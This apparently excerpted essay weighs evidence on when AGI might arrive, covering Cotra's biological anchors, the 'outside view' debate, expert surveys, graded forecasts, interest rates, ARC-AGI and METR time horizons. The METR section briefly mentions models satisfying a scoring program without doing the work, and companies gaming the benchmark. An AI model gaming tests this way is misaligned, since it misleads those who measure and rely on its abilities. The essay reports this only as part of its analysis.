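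Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, offers a reference class that supports the opposite conclusion. He says that two years before the first aeroplane and two years before the first nuclear weapon, people were saying that each was 50 years off. These cases are a good reason not to treat expert pessimism as strong evidence, but they don't give a base rate, because he picked them for being surprising. To get one, somebody would have to list all the technologies that experts called 50 years away and count how many arrived within three. Yudkowsky adds that others had predicted the same inventions would come decades earlier than they did, and he concludes that people can almost never predict when a new technology will arrive.

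### Biological anchors

The most ambitious attempt to get a date from a reference class came from Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used the human brain and its evolution. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain performs.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network of similar power. Cotra made several guesses, her "anchors", and weighted them. One of them was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed in the course of evolution.
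3. Project how much computation an AI developer could afford each year, given growing budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms, and find when it reaches the required amount.

The blogger Scott Alexander's 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*, gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky's essay is an imaginary conversation in which he tells Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy that they are making the same mistake. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. He says forecasters have a good graph only for the first. The brain shows how much computing power evolution needed, but he argues that evolution works so differently from engineers that this tells them almost nothing about how much they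 will need. He points out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks brains and AI systems are too different for one to provide a base rate for the other.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra was setting a rough upper limit, so she didn't have to assume that AGI would resemble a brain or come from 2020's methods. By the time a developer could afford to build it by brute force, somebody would probably have done so or found a cheaper way. He also argues this in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. As for the 20 watts, he said he would take an analysis of energy seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more energy and there were no better measure. He thought computation was worth studying because AI had improved steadily with more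 of it.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky's real disagreement was over whether brute force would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stall not far above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar design was a strong contender. Progress since then favours Karnofsky's view, although companies have added so much reinforcement learning that nobody has run exactly the test Yudkowsky described.

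Yudkowsky looks closer to the truth on the date. He thought 2050 was too late, while Karnofsky's median was about 2060. In February 2026 Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, revisited the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that Cotra had roughly predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation. The odd anchors hardly mattered, since the high and low ones cancelled out. Her big error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year, while the later estimate was about 200%.

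Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise for it as directly as for a narrow benchmark. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where most of the savings have already been found. Cotra had said that this was the part of the model she had studied least, and the blogger nostalgebraist had called it a weakness.

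Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander puts the gap that AI had to cross at about twelve orders of magnitude. Crossing it would take about 22 years at the slower rate but only about 12 at the faster one, which moves the date to 2032 if we count from 2020. The actual models are more complicated, but John Crox got a similar answer when he put the newer estimates into a model that Davidson had built on Cotra's. Its predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

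This is a good result for Cotra's general approach but only modest evidence for 2030. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has checked how much computation it requires, which is the part Yudkowsky attacked. A criticism by David Schneider-Joseph, which Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, makes this part look weaker still. To estimate how far AI algorithms fell short of the brain's, Cotra compared other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, even though algorithms improve about 190-fold in 20 years at her slow rate of 30% a year.

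Karnofsky's reading also limits the forecast's use for the 2029 question, because an upper limit in the 2050s is compatible with AGI in 2028. He said that someone who expects early AGI for reasons unrelated to biology would find nothing in Cotra's report to change her mind.

### The argument over the "outside view"

People often defend base rates by saying that a forecaster should take the outside view, which means setting aside the details of a case and looking at how similar cases turned out. Research on forecasting supports this when there are many similar cases. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people had started to use the phrase for almost anything, including:

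- extending a trend
- averaging several methods
- deferring to experts or markets
- adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction

He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class. Cotra's model appeared on both his list of things people call the outside view and his list of things they call the inside view. His main worry was that calling a hunch an "outside view" could give it the credibility of reference-class forecasting. He asked people to drop both terms and name the method they were using. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that many supposed reference classes are only analogies, with too few cases and too loose a resemblance.

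Someone who says "the outside view says 2029 is too soon" could be relying on the 4% estimate from Laplace's rule, a survey of experts, or a feeling that AGI is too strange to happen this decade. These reasons differ greatly in strength, so a listener can't judge the claim without knowing which one the speaker means.

A later reviewer of the post objected that Kokotajlo had gone too far, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and nobody proposes to ban those words. The reviewer had often made better predictions by remembering to take an outside view, and had seen conversations get worse when people used the slogan "taboo the outside view". The reviewer's milder advice was to ask people what they mean. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his original advice.

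A better defence came from another commenter, who argued that the two lists do have something in common: outside views are based on patterns in what has happened, and inside views on mechanisms, or how one thing causes another. On this account, Laplace's rule is an outside view of AGI, and the AI Futures Model is mostly an inside view. The distinction is useful because a pattern can hold even when nobody understands the mechanism behind it, though a mechanism can also break it. But the commenter didn't claim that outside views are more scientific or that each question has just one, which concedes most of what Kokotajlo wanted.

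### How much a base rate should move someone now

A forecaster who starts from Laplace's 4% has odds of about 1 to 24. She needs evidence that multiplies those odds by about 6 to reach Erdil's 20%, and by about 24 to reach Kokotajlo's 50%. If she starts from the 1.7% in the table, the factors are about 14 and 56.

One way to judge whether the evidence is that strong is to imagine the possible histories of AI as they looked in 1956. Nearly all those in which AGI arrives by the end of 2029 would include something like the progress seen by late 2026. It is harder to estimate what share of the other histories would include it too. If one in six would, the evidence multiplies the odds of AGI by 6, and the forecast rises from 4% to 20%. If only one in 24 would, it rises to 50%. Someone who thinks language models are a detour that many histories would take, with AGI still decades away, should choose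 a much larger share, and choosing half would raise her forecast to only 8%.

Nobody can count these histories, but a factor of 6 doesn't seem too large. For most of the period since 1956, AI could not hold a conversation, but it now writes most of the code at a leading AI company. A factor of 24 is harder to defend on this evidence alone, because systems can be superhuman at work that is easy to check and still lack skills that AGI needs.

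The starting point still matters after a forecaster updates on the evidence. If the evidence multiplies the odds by 6, a forecaster who starts at 1.7% ends at about 10%, and one who starts at 10% ends at 40%. Forecasters also have to avoid counting evidence twice. A forecaster who begins the count in 2012 because deep learning turned out to work so well has already used part of the evidence from 2026 to choose her reference class, so she can't give that part full weight again when she updates.

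But someone at 50% would be mistaken to average her forecast with the 4% and settle on 27%, because the 4% ignores everything she has learned about AI except that nobody has built AGI yet. Kokotajlo warns against mixing outside and inside estimates with weights chosen by intuition, and says this isn't what Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, recommends. If she doubts her reading of the evidence, she can reduce the factor she gives it. Cutting the factor from 24 to 10, for example, would lower her forecast from 50% to about 30%.

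## What surveys, forecasting panels and company leaders say, and how much it counts

Expert forecasts can serve as a check on one's own reading of the evidence. Thousands of AI researchers have answered survey questions about AGI, and the heads of AI companies give dates in interviews. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds that all of them have moved their dates earlier in recent years, but that none seems especially reliable. It concludes that expert opinion neither establishes nor rules out AGI before 2030.

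### Surveys and panels

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that emails people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises them.

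The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's latest dates for AGI. The website Metaculus collects forecasts from volunteers, and the figures below come from its list of AGI questions as it stood on 26 July 2026.

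Two other polls were about methods. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 published researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| Who was asked | When | What they forecast | Median date | Chance by about 2030 |
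|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | Under 10% (10% by 2037) |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Every task, as above | 2042 | |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Every occupation, as above | 2098 | |
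| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Same definition | 2047, if before 2100 | |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Over 50% |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 | Under 50% |
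| Published researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | Three to five years away | 47% of respondents said by October 2028 |
| AI researchers (AAAI) | 2025 | Scaling up current approaches produces AGI | No date | 76% called it unlikely or very unlikely, at any date |

The panel's dates are later than they look because they assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. Since 2050 is the median date under that assumption, the chance of AGI by then is roughly half of 80%, or 40%.

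The Metaculus dates depend on specific tests that may not measure general intelligence. To count as "weakly general", an AI has to pass a short list of tests, including a conversation test and a video game. One critic has pointed out that a system that clearly isn't a general intelligence could pass them all. The harder question also requires a robot to assemble a model car, which has little to do with cognitive work.

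People can think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and still expect it soon, so the AAAI result may not be a forecast that AGI is far away. In the Cybernews poll, two thirds of respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must have given both answers, so they expect the breakthrough soon. The poll is small, though, and 22% of its respondents said AGI already exists, which suggests they had a fairly undemanding idea of it.

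None of these groups is a random sample of people who understand AI. For its latest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied. It thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of the opposite bias, because people optimistic about a field may be more likely to work in it. Nobody knows whether the two biases cancel out.

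The trend toward earlier dates is clearer. The AI Impacts date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters have changed their forecasts even more. In 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, they put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1% and their median date at about 2081, using a somewhat different definition.

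### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts got answers decades apart to two questions that ought to have nearly the same answer. It asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The researchers' answers put the second milestone 69 years after the first in the 2023 survey and 56 years after it in the 2024 survey.

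Taken literally, this would mean two generations in which machines could do every task better than people but could not do all the jobs. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asked whether the respondents really imagined AI doing AI research better than humans for that long while the world carried on as normal. They probably didn't. Different people answered the two questions, and the word "task" may have made them think of something short and well defined, like a benchmark problem, and "occupation" of clients, responsibility and years of experience. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

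Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which a milestone reaches a given probability, and others for the probability that it will arrive by a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that alternative framings produce substantially different results, although a forecaster with a settled view would give matching answers. To get a single date, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. The 2047 figure comes from the combined curve, and many respondents would not recognise it as their own view.

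In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the data and pooled the two questions. By his calculation, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that a quarter of the experts gave it less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%.

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of AGI by 2030 at a little over 10% when the question was about tasks and well under 10% when it was about occupations. Both estimates are low, but neither is stable enough to settle a dispute between people who say 20% and people who say 50%.

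The Forecasting Research Institute also had a wording problem in 2025, when it asked experts about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops cures for cancer by itself. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute first reported this as the chance that the scenario would happen. A panelist could think the rapid scenario had almost no chance of coming true and still expect 23% of her colleagues to pick it as the closest of the three. The institute corrected its post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers complained. One critic added that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which left no option for people who expected less.

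### Company leaders and their staff

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each predicted AGI within five years, which means by spring 2030 at the latest. They were not all predicting the same thing, because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sets a much higher bar for AGI than OpenAI does. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027.

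*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' claims. The obvious explanation is that predicting an early date for AGI helps a company raise capital and recruit staff, and its leaders face few consequences if they turn out to be wrong. But companies also have a reason to avoid such claims, because warning that AI will soon surpass people invites regulation.

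Incentives can't explain every early date. Shane Legg predicted AGI in the late 2020s a decade before he helped found DeepMind, and in a 2023 interview with Patel he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. He defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically do, which is a lower bar than Hassabis's, though both work at the same company.

Employees mostly share their leaders' expectations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic staff and 39% of the American adults it surveyed expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

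Part of this gap probably exists because Anthropic's staff know more about what AI can do. They use the strongest models all day, and 59% of them say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. But many of them write software, which AI does unusually well, so their experience is a poor guide to how much AI helps in other jobs. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to apply to an AI company, and its employees usually own a stake in it.

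Many forecasters changed their predicted dates for AGI in the autumn of 2026, after METR reported on progress inside Anthropic. thezvi complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they should have done so months earlier, because the companies had been describing their pace all along. Waiting for an independent check was reasonable if company leaders usually exaggerate, and their past forecasts give some idea of whether they do.

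### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with predictions by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had done better but still underestimated it, and only the company leaders had mostly overestimated it. A reader who took "in six months" from a company leader to mean "in six to 18 months" would have predicted progress quite well.

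The table gives some of the forecasts Todd scored, plus one about the International Mathematical Olympiad that the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) scored itself. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
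| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
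| Gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters: 2.3%; experts: 8.6% | Achieved in July 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Achieved in 2026 |

Research mathematics was the biggest surprise. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Claude helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026.

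Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to expect a small rise in a benchmark score to be followed by another small one. If a score grows by a constant factor, its rises in percentage points get larger, since doubling adds 2 points to a score of 2% but 10 points to a score of 10%.

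These explanations suggest that most of the misses happened because the fast trend continued. The seven misses are therefore weaker evidence against the forecasters than seven unrelated ones would be. Some forecasts instead overestimated progress. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%.

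*AI 2027* made the same mistake on that benchmark. It predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score had risen only to 74.5% by then, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked all their predictions for the year and estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. They estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and raised that to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.

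The scenario's predictions about revenue did better than its predictions about research. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had assumed. By September 2026 the leading company, Anthropic, had revenue of about $65 billion a year, compared with the predicted $38 billion.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. They graded their own predictions, and the result depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% for the same data. Still, few other forecasters published predictions precise enough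 to grade. Critics called the scenario wildly aggressive, but the pace it predicted was about one and a half times the actual pace.

Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which collects prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and counted only the one about the olympiad gold medal as correct. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

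The best-known miss is Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He didn't specify whose code he meant, which made the forecast easy both to mock and to defend. It was far off for the world's programmers as a whole, but early and fairly close for Anthropic, where Claude was writing most of the company's code by 2026.

Todd and the Ledger can both be right. A forecast that comes true eight months late is a miss if the grader checks only the deadline, but it is still useful to someone planning several years ahead. The Ledger also picks the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. Even graders looking at the same events can disagree. The Ledger counts Altman's forecast about agents as a miss, while Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that their own prediction, that coding agents would start to work more like employees in 2025,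 was fairly accurate.

An error of one year in a company leader's prediction can change the answer to the 2029 question. If such predictions typically come true up to a year late, AGI predicted for the end of 2027 would still arrive just before the deadline, but AGI predicted for 2029 would arrive after it.

### From benchmarks to AGI

People who underestimated progress on benchmarks may also be expecting AGI too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Someone who expected AI to take until the 2050s to solve a famous open problem presumably expected slow progress in other kinds of thinking too.

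The forecasters' underestimates of benchmark progress are weaker evidence that AGI is closer than they think than they seem, because the same forecasters did well on questions about the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026, and there have been none. If benchmark scores can rise this fast while most jobs stay the same, a forecaster could be wrong about the benchmarks and still be right that AGI is far off. She would have overestimated how hard the benchmarks were for AI, or how closely they resembled real work.

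A simple correction shows how much the errors could matter. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it came close in 13 months, so he had overestimated the wait by a factor of about four. In spring 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters expected to wait 24 and 21 years for AGI. If they are making an error of the same size, their median dates move to about 2032 and 2031. This correction is probably too large for a milestone that includes every non-physical occupation, and it still leaves both medians after 2029. But it would make a 20% or 30% chance of AGI before 2029 plausible.

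Superforecasters' skill may also not extend to forecasts this far ahead. The evidence for it comes from questions that resolve within months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away. The start of 2029 is more than 700 days away, and 2047 is about 20 years away. People become good at forecasting partly by finding out quickly where they went wrong, and nobody has had that feedback about AGI.

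The same problem applies to forecasts made by AI. In September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition. Developers can improve these systems by giving them only old information and checking their predictions against what happened next. No such test exists for the arrival of AGI, so the systems have to extrapolate from other kinds of questions.

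### Financial markets

Investors lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to think harder than survey respondents. If they expected AGI soon, the effect should appear in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. In the standard economic model,

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer money now to money later, g is the expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have little reason to save, which raises ρ. Interest rates should therefore rise whether traders expect AGI to go very well or very badly.

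Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth without AGI is 2%, which makes the real interest rate 3%. Suppose also that AGI would raise growth to 20% a year from the start of 2029. If traders were certain that AGI would arrive then, the rate on a ten-year bond bought at the start of 2027 would be about 17%. If they are unsure, we weight each outcome by its probability and by how much an extra dollar would be worth in it, which is much less in the richer world with AGI. A 50% chance of AGI then gives a rate of about 7.8%, and a 20% chance about 4.7%.

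In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued from low long-term real interest rates that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. (The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, is the claim that prices already reflect available information.) In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. In the simple model, this means traders lowered their growth expectations or thought extreme outcomes had become less likely.

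These conclusions are open to doubt because interest rates also respond to government borrowing and central banks. US ten-year real rates rose by about three percentage points between 2021 and 2023 while the Federal Reserve fought inflation. In the example above, a 20% chance of AGI adds only 1.7 points, which ordinary changes could hide, while a 50% chance adds 4.8 points, which would be much harder to miss. Interest rates are therefore stronger evidence that investors don't share Kokotajlo's view than that they don't share Erdil's.

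The model also assumes that people in general get richer. If they expect AI to take their wages while the gains go to a few owners, they might save more, and interest rates could fall.

A trader who is sure AGI will come early also has no easy way to correct bond prices. She could bet against long-term bonds, but she might lose money for years before other traders agreed with her, and her winnings would be worth little if AI had killed everyone or made everyone rich. A small group with better information could therefore be right about AGI without moving the market much.

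Share prices are even harder to interpret. High valuations for AI companies show that investors expect large profits, but a company could earn those from very good software that falls well short of AGI. For the stock market as a whole, faster growth raises future profits, while higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today. When γ is 1 and profits keep the same share of the economy, the two effects cancel, and expectations of AGI would not change the ratio of share prices to current profits.

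## Do benchmark trends show progress toward AGI?

Benchmarks test AI directly, so their results don't depend on anyone's motives or forecasting record. But people still disagree about what the results mean, as in the argument over a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In April 2025, a sceptic listed reasons against early AGI on the Effective Altruism Forum, starting with low scores on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle in the benchmark contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 scored about 0%, and the best reasoning models at the time scored under 5%. By September 2026, the best reported score was 95%.

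One reading is that the sceptic's evidence is out of date. Low scores were supposed to show that AI couldn't handle unfamiliar problems, but within 18 months it could handle these. A commenter had warned at the time that this could happen, since models often score near zero on a benchmark for years and then master it within one or two model generations.

The other reading is that ARC-AGI-2 never measured general intelligence. François Chollet, who designed the puzzles, had said in January 2025 that passing the first version says little about how close a system is to human intelligence. The sceptic agreed, and wrote in the same discussion that even a score of 100% would not show that a system was AGI. (Another commenter thought Chollet had moved the goalposts since he introduced the puzzles in 2019.)

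The second reading is probably right about what the puzzles measure, but the original argument still fails. If low scores are evidence against early AGI, high scores must be evidence for it. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance. She thinks AI has a 90% chance of mastering ARC-AGI-2 by late 2026 if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 45% chance if it isn't. Continued failure would have lowered her forecast to 2%, so success should raise it to 18%. If she thinks success was equally likely either way, the 2025 scores should not have affected her forecast.

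The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a third version in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them, but the best model at release scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

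AI took about five years to do well on the first version of the puzzles, about 18 months on the second and perhaps six months on the third. A sceptic who relies on whichever test AI currently fails will probably need a new one soon. But a computer can check answers to all three versions immediately, and companies can train their models on similar puzzles, so progress on them is weak evidence of progress on work that is harder to check.

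### How METR measures a time horizon

Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no ceiling in principle, and its unit is easier to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the details of the method. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR checks for runs in which the model satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, and fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

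P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

H is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In August 2025 METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. A logistic curve through both points has a slope, b, of about 0.8 and gives a 99% horizon of only half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. In May 2026 Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%.

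That half-minute figure overstates how erratic GPT-5 was. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks suit a model can therefore give it much longer tasks than its 80% horizon suggests.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
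| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours, on a larger set of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the first five values. The last comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the figure for Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months to the news site The Information. Both numbers are second-hand, so they deserve less confidence than the older values.

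### How precise the horizons are

Even METR's values have wide margins of error. Lee points out that its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To measure a model well, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had.

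The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it sometimes has few or no successful attempts to average. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that remains untested.

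It is also unclear whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

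This finding makes the recent trend look stronger. Most of the rise in the 50% horizon from GPT-4 to o1 was within the easy range, but the horizon has since grown on harder tasks without slowing down.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

The more serious complaint is that METR measures the wrong thing. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that its tasks are too contrived to show much about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, a program scores the answers, which leaves little room for judgement. No other agents compete or cooperate with the model, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes do lasting damage. He also thinks METR measured how long the tasks take humans using a small, unrepresentative group of its staff's peers.

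Companies could also train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of roughly one to four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, and their descriptions were public. A company could generate or buy similar exercises and raise its model's horizon without making the model better at much else. METR has since added tasks, which makes this harder.

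When the best models could do hour-long tasks about half the time, Epoch AI asked why billions of people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. Part of the answer is that this task length, called the time horizon, differs between fields. METR found that time horizons in other fields had grown at similar rates but were very different in length, and it expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it.

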